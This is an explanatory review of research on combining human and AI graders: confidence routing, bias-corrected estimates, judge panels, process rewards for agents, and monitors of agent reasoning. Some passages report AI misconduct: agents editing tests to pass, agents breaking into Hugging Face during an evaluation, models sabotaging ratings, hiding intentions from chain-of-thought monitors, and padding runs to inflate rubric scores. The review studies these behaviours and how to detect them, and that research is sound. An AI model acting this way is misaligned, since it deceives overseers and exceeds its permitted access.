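| Search results and quotations | No significant change | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | No significant change | 89.3% |
| All of these and the confidence score | 70.0% | 88.9% |

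Without help, individuals were now right on 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. This is close to the 75.1% for people who had seen quotations, which suggests practice accounts for much of the rise to 91.3%. The remaining difference in total accuracy may partly reflect the later round's fewer ratings per sentence, which make a majority vote less reliable.

Routing still helped, because people in every group remained more accurate than the grader on the sentences they received. But quotations no longer helped, and showing everything made people significantly less accurate. Perhaps experienced raters had learned to find good evidence, so the grader's selection added little. An organisation that tests a checking tool on new staff could easily overestimate how much it will help them a few months later.

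### When people and AI do better together

Jain and colleagues' result is unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

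On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

The result depended strongly on which one was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns with AI systems of equal accuracy:

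| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of a task to people and others to the AI in advance. Those showed a small average gain over whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, but it wasn't statistically significant. Showing people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference.

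DeepMind's grader was better than people across all 1,918 sentences, but people were better on the 280 where its confidence was lowest. Routing those sentences to people can therefore turn the unfavourable case, where the grader is better, into the favourable one, where people are. Showing people the grader's verdicts on those sentences didn't help, though the meta-analysis might suggest it would. The grader was wrong on about 40% of them, and each wrong verdict came with a plausible argument.

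The same three researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies, decided which to include and extracted the results. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check and not a formal test of reliability. The analysis covers 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure shrinks to −0.20 without outlying experiments but is still clearly negative.

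Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results this time. Because the experiments differed in many other ways, this doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The result fits with DeepMind's finding that people added more by judging selected sentences than by judging all of them.

### Larger tests of routing in 2026

Jain has led two follow-up studies, which test similar ideas on a wider range of tasks. Neither is an exact replication, and neither found much benefit from routing.

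The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions about science, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, and people's majority vote got 49.9%. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this gain of 0.4 percentage points from chance. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence didn't reliably identify them. On questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

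Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, deliberately chose tasks that neither people nor models do very well, including spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions. Compared with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the majority vote of three people without help came out like this:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
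|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. A perfect router, which always picked a right answer if either had one, would reach 78.0%. For a real router,

accuracy = Sonnet's accuracy + A − B

where A is the share of all questions that the router sends to people and only people get right, and B is the share that it sends to people and only Sonnet gets right. Sending a random half of the questions to people would give about 65.3 + 6.35 − 7.75 = 63.9%, which is worse than using Sonnet alone. A router has to find the 12.7% without also picking up too much of the 15.5%.

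None of the methods the team tried did this consistently. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures, models and kinds of help. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points below that of the better of the two alone.

The main problem was telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adjusting the scores to improve calibration doesn't necessarily help. A model that is right 65% of the time and reports 65% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which questions need a person.

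Some confidence scores are much less reliable. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had a model use written descriptions to predict the results of rolling 500 three-sided dice. The model's average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the dice, and 0.4 when it said only that they were weighted. The predictions were about equally inaccurate in both cases.

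Lail also points out that a grader may be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because qualified people disagree, and that another expert label helps much more in the first case. In a test on sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled, picking items by the model's estimated lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than picking them by total uncertainty, for the same number of new labels. But picking the items with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

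DeepMind's grader had several advantages over the models in the follow-ups. The team had trained it for one task, its confidence came from about 33 separate fact-checks, and the threshold suited that set of sentences. Shi and colleagues fitted their routing rules to several tasks at once and tested them on new questions, including some from two kinds of task not used in the fitting. Routing therefore probably works best when an organisation can test a grader thoroughly on the kind of work it will do later.

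The two follow-ups also support the warning about showing people a model's answers. In one of Shi and colleagues' conditions, people saw three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument. On the questions Sonnet had got wrong, their majority vote was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without help. In another condition, Gemini divided each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. On the questions Gemini had got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The groups took part in separate studies and may have differed in other ways, so some of these drops might not be due to the help.

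### Reasons to keep people involved

DeepMind's grader is now old, and a stronger one would leave fewer mistakes for people to correct. Jain and colleagues give three reasons for keeping people involved anyway.

People may continue to have different strengths from models, so a person may catch a mistake or trick that a model misses. Shi and colleagues found some support for this. People's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's, while Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.60 with Gemini's. Adding a person therefore brings in more new information than adding the other model, even though people were slightly less accurate. But that information is only useful if someone can tell when to believe the person, and the routing experiments suggest that this is the harder problem. Seeing a model's answers may also make people's errors more like the model's, which would remove the advantage.

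Their second reason concerns values. People's preferences change, and a model can't be sure what people will want in a new situation without asking them. A very capable model might predict their answers accurately, but checking those predictions would still require asking some people. This is a good argument for having people set the standard and audit the grader, but a much weaker one for having them grade every item. It doesn't apply to factual questions, such as whether strawberries contain vitamin C.

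The third reason is that a future model might deliberately sabotage its ratings, and people have more experience guarding against untrustworthy people than against untrustworthy models. Routing by confidence offers little protection against this, because the model's own confidence determines which sentences people see. A model that gave the same false verdict in all 50 attempts would have a confidence of 1, so no person would check the sentence. If people also checked a random sample of sentences, they would catch some of these cases.

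People who do see such a case may be less likely to catch it if a model has helped them. Shi and colleagues asked people to judge detailed plans for an AI agent's actions. People without help correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for those who saw Sonnet's suggested answers and 84.9% for those who worked through Gemini's smaller questions. Both groups with help were better at recognising safe plans.

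## How many expert grades a model grader can replace

Routing determines who grades each item, but a team often needs only an average, such as the share of a model's proofs that are correct. It may have thousands of machine grades and enough money for a few hundred expert grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that an average based only on the expert grades is imprecise and one based only on the machine grades is biased. Combining them can give a better estimate, and the team can calculate roughly how many expert grades this saves.

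### Correcting the machine's average

Machine grades can put models in the wrong order even when the grader is fairly accurate. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and 20 incorrectly. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. If the grader's answers serve as the key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the grader's mistakes, and B scores 85 because it shares only 5. The true scores are 85 for A and 95 for B. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that on questions with two possible answers, this reversal always happens when the models being graded get right everything the grader does and more.

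Prediction-powered inference corrects the bias by using a random sample of items that experts have also graded:

estimate = average machine grade on the other items + average of (expert grade − machine grade) on the sample

Suppose experts grade 500 proofs and pass 62% of them. The machine passes 71% of the same proofs and 70% of 10,000 others. The estimated expert pass rate is 70% + (62% − 71%) = 61%. This is below the experts' 62% because the 500 proofs seem to be a little better than the rest, judging by the machine's grades.

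A poor grader can make this estimate less precise than the expert grades alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight, λ:

estimate = expert average + λ × (machine average on the other items − machine average on the sample)

When λ is 0, this ignores the machine, and when λ is 1, it is the original method. If there are very many machine grades, the variance of the estimate (the square of its typical error) is

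(σₑ² − 2λρσₑσₘ + λ²σₘ²) ÷ n

Here n is the number of expert grades, σₑ and σₘ are the standard deviations of the expert and machine grades, and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is lowest when λ = ρσₑ ÷ σₘ, which leaves

σₑ²(1 − ρ²) ÷ n

Expert grades alone have a variance of σₑ² ÷ n, so n expert grades now do the work of n ÷ (1 − ρ²):

| Correlation with experts | 500 expert grades do the work of |
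|---|---|
| 0.3 | 549 |
| 0.6 | 781 |
| 0.8 | 1,389 |
| 0.9 | 2,632 |

With 10,000 machine grades instead of an unlimited number, the figure drops from 781 to about 760. More machine grades can't raise it much, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample.

The weight λ matters most for weak graders. If both sets of grades have the same standard deviation and the correlation is 0.3, fixing λ at 1 multiplies the variance by 1.4, so 500 expert grades give only as much precision as 357 would on their own. But a team has to estimate the best λ from its expert grades, and having few of them adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed grades, if the same n expert grades are also used to estimate λ, the method helps only when the correlation exceeds 1 ÷ √(n − 2). With 27 expert grades, the correlation must exceed 0.2.

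*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63, and advises against using a grader whose ρ² is below 0.2. Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on uncorrected machine grades. In simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when the grader agreed with people almost perfectly, and this held for many measures of agreement. This is probably because such a grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias can look like a real difference.

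### Why the saving is usually at most half

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any such method could save when the model being tested is better than its grader, as a new frontier model may well be. Their theorem assumes that:

- experts and the grader both mark each answer simply right or wrong;
- experts grade a random sample, and the estimate has no bias;
- the grader agrees with experts at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right.

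Under these conditions, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so adding machine grades, however many, improves precision by at most as much as doubling the number of expert grades would. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same grades can be more precise than the optimally weighted one.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and the grader also makes 200 mistakes. The most useful grader with that many mistakes would catch every wrong answer:

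| | Grader approves | Grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 200 |

Even then, half of the grader's rejections are mistaken. Its ρ² is 0.375, so each expert grade gives as much information as 1.6 would without the grader. If the model and the grader are both right 99% of the time, the figure rises to 1.98, but it stays below 2 as long as the two are equally accurate.

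A model grader can agree with experts most of the time without replacing any of their grades. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a grader approves a random 90% of its answers. The grader's average grade is correct, and it agrees with experts 82% of the time. But its grades have zero correlation with the experts' grades, so using it doesn't reduce the number of expert grades needed.

A stronger grader can exceed the limit of two. If it makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit is four, and if it makes ε times as many, the limit is 2 ÷ ε. Gains above two may also be possible when judging is much easier than solving, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised grader. In practice, the gains were often well below the limit. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker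 Llama-2-7B. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama-3-70B, a somewhat weaker model. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The limit also need not apply to proof grading with a reference solution. In Grayzel's test, experts passed only 28.5% of the proofs, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts on 87.5%, so the grader was right far more often than the proofs were. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.73 between the model's grades and the experts'. With that correlation, 500 expert grades combined with the model's grades would give an estimate as precise as a little over 1,000 expert grades alone, so even this fairly favourable case would save only slightly more than half of the expert grades.

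A team can also choose more carefully which items experts grade. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that a study is more efficient if people rate more of the kinds of items on which machine grades predict human grades poorly. Dorner and colleagues found that sampling separately from different groups of items still rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for frontier models.

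### Accepting only confident verdicts

Prediction-powered inference corrects an average but can't show which individual verdicts are wrong. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use expert or other human labels to decide when to accept a verdict. Their method guarantees that accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate. The guarantee has a small, chosen risk of failing because the labelled sample might be unrepresentative.

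Suppose a team wants at least 90% agreement and accepts a 10% risk of missing that target. It compares the grader with people on 500 labelled items and tries lower and lower confidence thresholds (the counts are invented):

| Confidence threshold | Items at or above it | Disagreements | Upper bound on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 3 | 6.6% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 12 | 8.8% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 26 | 11.1% |

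The upper bound allows for luck in the sample. At a threshold of 0.80, the observed disagreement is 8.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be over 10%, so the team goes back to 0.90. Jung and colleagues prove that a threshold chosen this way meets the target with at least the chosen probability.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the grader may then have to skip most items. To get better scores, Jung and colleagues gave a model examples of several annotators' choices, had it predict how each would judge a new item, and averaged the predictions. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error.

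They also started with a cheap model and passed an item to a stronger one only when confidence was too low. They tested this on human preferences between summaries and between chatbot answers, repeating each test with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Summaries judged | Runs reaching 90% agreement | Chatbot answers judged | Runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
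| GPT-4's stated probability used as the threshold | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The method met its targets about as often as promised but left more than a third of the items without a verdict. People also disagreed with one another more on the chatbot answers it skipped. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) repeated the comparison on four datasets and again found that using GPT-4's confidence without adjustment was unreliable. On two of the datasets, this approach never reached 85% agreement.

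The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness, and assumes that the labelled items resemble the ones the grader will judge later. Jung and colleagues tested this assumption by choosing thresholds on answers from one group of chatbots and applying them to answers from another. The method still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This result is encouraging for grading new chatbots, but moving from school mathematics to research proofs would be a much larger change.

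Someone still has to judge the items the grader skips. Dorner and colleagues warn that leaving them out can bias the tested model's score. For example, a model that fails mostly on confusing questions will look better if the grader skips those questions. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reduces the number of skipped items by having the grader search the web when it is uncertain. The grader marks the remaining skipped items for human review, but the paper's experiments exclude them.

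### Graders that resemble the models they judge

A grader's bias can differ from one model to the next, so a correction estimated for one model may be wrong for another. One reason is that some models are more similar to the grader than others. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa. It defines chance agreement as how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. If two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, chance agreement is 82%. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and distinguishes between different wrong answers.

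Nine models judged 39 models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. This was partly because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version).

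They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern, and also finds that models share more errors when they have the same developer or base architecture. Both studies relied largely on multiple-choice questions, and neither shows that making a grader less similar to the models it grades would remove its bias. Still, the trend is a problem for anyone who hopes that better graders will need less human checking.

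Researchers disagree about how much graders favour their own answers. A model may approve its own wrong answer only because it finds the question hard, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes testing whether it prefers its own wrong answers more often than wrong answers from a similarly capable model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every model tested on medical questions ranked its own answers higher than outside models did. Telling the judges who had written each answer slightly reduced the effect, so hiding the names offers little protection. The outside models can also make mistakes, but it is unlikely that every judge was right about its own answers and the outside models were wrong.

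### What a panel of graders adds

Using graders from several companies seems like an obvious solution, but their shared errors limit how much it helps. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with

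effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation of errors)

With k = 9 judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives an effective panel size of 2.18. At that correlation, the effective size would stay below 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many judges the panel had. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel.

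Larger panels gave similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimated that a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions provided 2.6 effective votes, although the panel beat every individual judge. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models provided about two effective votes when they counted errors the same way as Kohli.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. The exact numbers may therefore not apply to proofs, where an error is usually less a matter of opinion. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that language models shared errors with a different kind of automatic judge, and that these errors persisted in the vendors' more expensive versions. In that study, passing doubtful items to a stronger grader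 brought only small gains.

Choosing less similar graders helps somewhat. Li and colleagues replaced one or two of the most accurate judges in panels of five or seven with less accurate ones that made different mistakes, and the panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well a compression program could shorten their answers together. Groups of five chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. This method needs no expert grades, but most of the errors remain.

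Unanimous agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Experts can catch some of these errors by checking a random sample of the unanimous answers, as they can with a single grader's confident verdicts.

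## AI agents: grading long runs of reasoning and tool use

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching the web, editing files or running commands. It reads the results and decides what to do next. For an agent, a step is usually one action and the reasoning behind it. A task can take a hundred steps or more, and often the only clear check on the work comes at the end, when a program runs tests or compares the answer with the correct one.

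Mistakes also spread further in a long run. An agent that blames the wrong file at step 5 may spend the next fifty steps repairing code that was fine. But an agent's run, unlike a written proof, includes a record of what the tools returned. If the agent writes that all the tests passed, a program can look up the output or run the tests again. For steps like these, a grader doesn't have to judge how convincing the text is, and the errors that language models share matter much less.

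### Checking steps against the record

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, built graders that do only this kind of checking. After a run ends, a program picks out the items it can check and applies fixed rules to them. No language model judges anything. The rules depend on the task:

- For questions about documents, the program checks that the passages the agent cites really appear in its sources.
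- For code, it reruns tests on the recorded version of the program.
- For questions about images, it repeats the agent's cropping of the picture and compares the agent's claims with its answer.
- For mathematics, it checks the numerical equations.

Each check gives a score from 0 to 1, and a weighted total of these scores gives the process reward, P. The final answer separately earns an outcome reward, E. The reward for a run is

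w × E + (1 − w) × P

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The process reward goes to the steps that produced the checked items, and the outcome reward goes to the last step. Here are four invented runs with four equally weighted checks each:

| Run | Final answer | Checks passed | Reward, w = 0.5 | Reward, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
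| C | Wrong | 3 of 4 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| D | Wrong | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

An outcome reward alone gives A and B the same score, and likewise C and D. But if w is low enough, a well-documented wrong answer scores higher than a poorly documented right one, as C does compared with B in the last column. Xu and colleagues use only outcome rewards for the first 50 training updates, then pick a new random w for each group of attempts at a problem.

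The process reward matters most when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. Training compares each reward with the group's average, so with the outcome reward alone, four right answers produce no training signal. Process scores still separate them, and dividing by the standard deviation scales even small differences to nearly the same size whatever w is. In such groups the checks control the training almost completely, so a badly chosen check could do real damage.

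The table shows the percentage of problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved. Answering HotpotQA questions requires facts from several documents, LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and MATH-Vision has mathematics problems with images. The average also includes scores from two years of the AIME competition.

| Training | HotpotQA | LiveCodeBench | MATH-Vision | Average of five tests |
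|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 40.5 | 30.1 | 38.8 |
| Outcome reward | 57.7 | 48.0 | 33.2 | 45.0 |
| Outcome reward and a model judge | 58.3 | 48.7 | 35.2 | 46.4 |
| Outcome reward and fixed checks | 60.2 | 49.6 | 34.5 | 48.0 |

The fixed checks helped on every test, and they also helped a 9-billion-parameter model, but most of the improvement came from the outcome reward. The checks' lead over the model judge is small and comes partly from AIME 2025, where it amounts to one problem out of 30. The judge had only 9 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have done better. The 9-billion-parameter judge beat the checks on MATH-Vision, where repeating a crop shows that the agent looked at part of a picture but not that it understood what it saw.

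Xu and colleagues found that process rewards alone did very little. A model rewarded only for finding the supporting facts listed in the HotpotQA data answered 47.3% of the questions correctly, hardly more than with no training. Adding the outcome reward raised this to 61.4%. Their agents worked in fairly short runs, and most of the checks cover one step at a time, so we can learn little from the results about errors that develop over a hundred steps.

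### Scoring a coding run before it ends

Running a coding agent to the end is expensive, so it would help to know early which attempts are worth continuing. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, had a language model predict this from the unfinished run. They didn't train the judge for the task. It works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular problem and stage, and cites evidence from the run for each mark:

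score = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

Suppose an agent has reproduced a bug (weight 2, mark 1), partly found its cause (weight 3, mark 0.5) and not tested any fix (weight 1, mark 0). Its score is (2 + 1.5 + 0) ÷ 6, or about 0.58.

The team tested this method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. The agent produced eight continuations at a time, each 20 steps long, and the judge chose which ones to extend. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as the agent, the method solved 67.6% of the tasks. Picking one of eight complete runs at random solved 58.6%, and picking with the best competing grader, which read all eight complete runs, solved 63.4%. A perfect grader would have reached 76.2%. Judging only the first 20 steps solved 64.8%, with about 15% of the tokens that the competing grader used.

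Early scores worked at all partly because these agents rarely gave up a wrong theory of what caused the bug, although they often recovered from opening an unhelpful file. Still, a grader needs to see more than the search for the cause. Agents typically made their first edit around step 22 and first tested an edit around step 28. A smaller model trained on rubric scores solved 48.1% of the test tasks when the agent runs used for training were stopped after 10 steps, compared with 52.7% when they were stopped after 40. Opening the right files was a poor sign of success, because failing agents often opened them too.

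Across three such experiments with 40-step runs, the trained models solved an average of 51.6% of the test tasks. Training on complete runs and real test results gave 49.7% and used about twice as many tokens. The difference is small enough that luck in training could explain it. Still, it is surprising that the rubric did as well as the tests, because when two runs had different test results, the rubric ranked the better one higher only 60.9% of the time. The rubric probably did well partly because all eight runs had the same outcome in 43.8% of the groups. The model would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail result in those groups, but the rubric could still rank the runs.

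Yao and colleagues removed the tests from the daily grading, but the tests still shaped the grader's standard, because a stronger model had written the training rubrics after seeing which earlier runs passed.

### Longer runs get higher scores

The judge's score can rank unfinished runs, but it favoured length when used to grade each step as it happens. The team took one Nemotron run for each of the 500 tasks and had the judge score it every ten steps, without comparing it with other runs. The average score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs and their final results were the same throughout.

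Its predictions also got worse. Yao and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, which for each run is

−log(probability the judge gave to what actually happened)

Lower scores are better, and a judge that always answered 0.5 would score 0.693. The rubric judge scored 0.755 at step 10, slightly worse than that, and 3.514 at step 100, which is what a judge would score if it always gave the true result a probability of only 3%. By step 100, the rubric judge had become very confident about many runs that failed.

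A likely explanation is that a longer run contains more of the things a rubric lists, such as edits, tests and corrected mistakes, even when the agent is working on the wrong problem. If a training program rewarded the agent for each rise in its score, the agent would receive about 0.05 for an average stretch of ten steps just because the run was longer, and it could learn to prolong its runs.

Comparing runs only at the same step removes most of this bias. If every run's score at step 40 is 0.2 too high, subtracting the group's average cancels the error. The training experiments compared runs this way, and the agents' runs became shorter over time. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend the judge for choosing between runs of equal length and advise against using it as a general process reward model. A person who reads a single score of 0.85 for a long run has no other runs to compare it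 with, and should give it little weight.

### Monitors that read reasoning for misconduct

Some graders, which researchers call monitors, look for misconduct instead of mistakes. Suppose an agent has to repair a program and instead edits the test that the program fails. The log shows a change to a test file, which might be legitimate. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that changing the test is easier than fixing the bug, a monitor that reads the reasoning has much stronger evidence of misconduct.

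OpenAI monitors its own coding agents with a version of GPT-5.4, which reads their tool use and reasoning after each session and sends suspicious cases to people (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). As with routing by confidence, people see only the cases the model selects. The monitor was not running in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI has said that the monitor would probably have caught them.

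In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want AI companies to report how well monitors perform when they see only an agent's actions, only its reasoning, or both. Comparing monitors that see both with monitors that see only the actions shows how much the reasoning helps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish some comparison of this kind, but they use different tasks and measures, so their results aren't directly comparable.

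Question answering gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and looked for admissions that a hint had influenced them. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning contained an admission, the answer shown to the user did not, so a monitor that read only the answer would have missed the influence. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint had an influence, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. The figures may be quite different for agents, whose actions often give a monitor more evidence than a short answer does.

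A monitor can use a model's reasoning only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text, and treats its faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning as a separate problem that needs its own tests. Penalising a model during training for what its reasoning reveals can make that reasoning less faithful, because the model can learn to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave.

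Reasoning may already be getting less useful to monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. This is partly because the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. OpenAI says its evidence that such models could evade monitors comes largely from tests that told them to try, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than an earlier model. Davies and Bearman note that the company released Astra anyway, which suggests that publishing bad results may not be enough to preserve readable reasoning.

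### What a monitor does when it knows the answer

Giving monitors the correct answer in a test can make them look better than they are. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* measured this with eight model monitors and 237 physics solutions. Having the correct answer raised the monitors' average balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796, but nearly all of the extra errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers. They showed no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions that had a right answer but bad reasoning. That sample is small, and the lead author had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24, but people would most want a monitor for solutions like these.

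The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false information and left the solutions unchanged:

| Solution | What the monitor was told | Change in how often it reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, flawed reasoning | The solution's wrong answer is correct | Down 66 percentage points |
| Right answer, sound reasoning | A different, wrong answer is correct | Up 58 percentage points |

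Both changes are relative to telling the monitor the true answer. When a wrong answer was confirmed as correct, the monitors caught far fewer errors than when they had no answer. When a right answer was contradicted, they began reporting errors in sound solutions, and in 83% of these new reports they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. A person would see what looked like a careful diagnosis of a particular line.

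The same risk arises with agents whenever a monitor can see that the task succeeded. A passing test suite may bias the monitor in the agent's favor, much as a matching answer does, even if the agent edited the tests to make them pass. Nobody has shown this for coding agents with the same experiment, but it would be sensible to have a monitor record its judgment of the actions before it sees the result.

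### Did the written steps matter?

A grader that reads reasoning can also be wrong about which parts of it influenced the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared what judges thought was important with what actually changed a model's answer. To measure the actual effect, they used rollouts, as Math-Shepherd had done, but with 50 from each step, all by the model that wrote the solution. Then

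importance of a step = share of rollouts reaching the original answer after the step − share reaching it before the step

The aim is to explain what the model did, whether its original answer was right or wrong. In one solution to a geometry problem, two sentences look equally important but had different effects on the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and will check again, which did not change the chance. In the later one, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a wrong sign.

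Fifty rollouts are too few to measure one small change reliably, so the team pooled neighbouring steps where the chance stayed level. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure it had changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, which used solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

Language models with up to 32 billion parameters then rated the importance of each step from its text. The best of them did better than guessing, but its score was only a ninth of what a perfect judge could get, given the random error in the rollouts. Training the models on examples helped, with very different results for right and wrong answers:

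| Final answer of the solution | Trained graders' score | Highest possible score | Consequential steps among the top 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.28 to 0.30 | About 0.6 | 55% to 60% |
| Right | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.51 to 0.64 | 8% to 16% |

(The score combines precision and recall, and guessing would get about 0.02. The last column covers the steps that the graders rated most important.)

A person who used the best trained grader to decide what to read would therefore do fairly well with failed solutions and badly with successful ones. Even the result for failed solutions may overstate how useful the grader is, because the consequential step in a failed solution is often the one that states the final answer. That step is easy to recognise and tells the reader little about what went wrong.

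This is a bigger problem for graders that measure a step's utility (whether it helps to reach the answer) than for graders that check only its validity. A step with a low importance score may still be necessary to the solution. If a model would always work out the same sum next, writing the sum down doesn't change the likely result, but the argument still depends on it.

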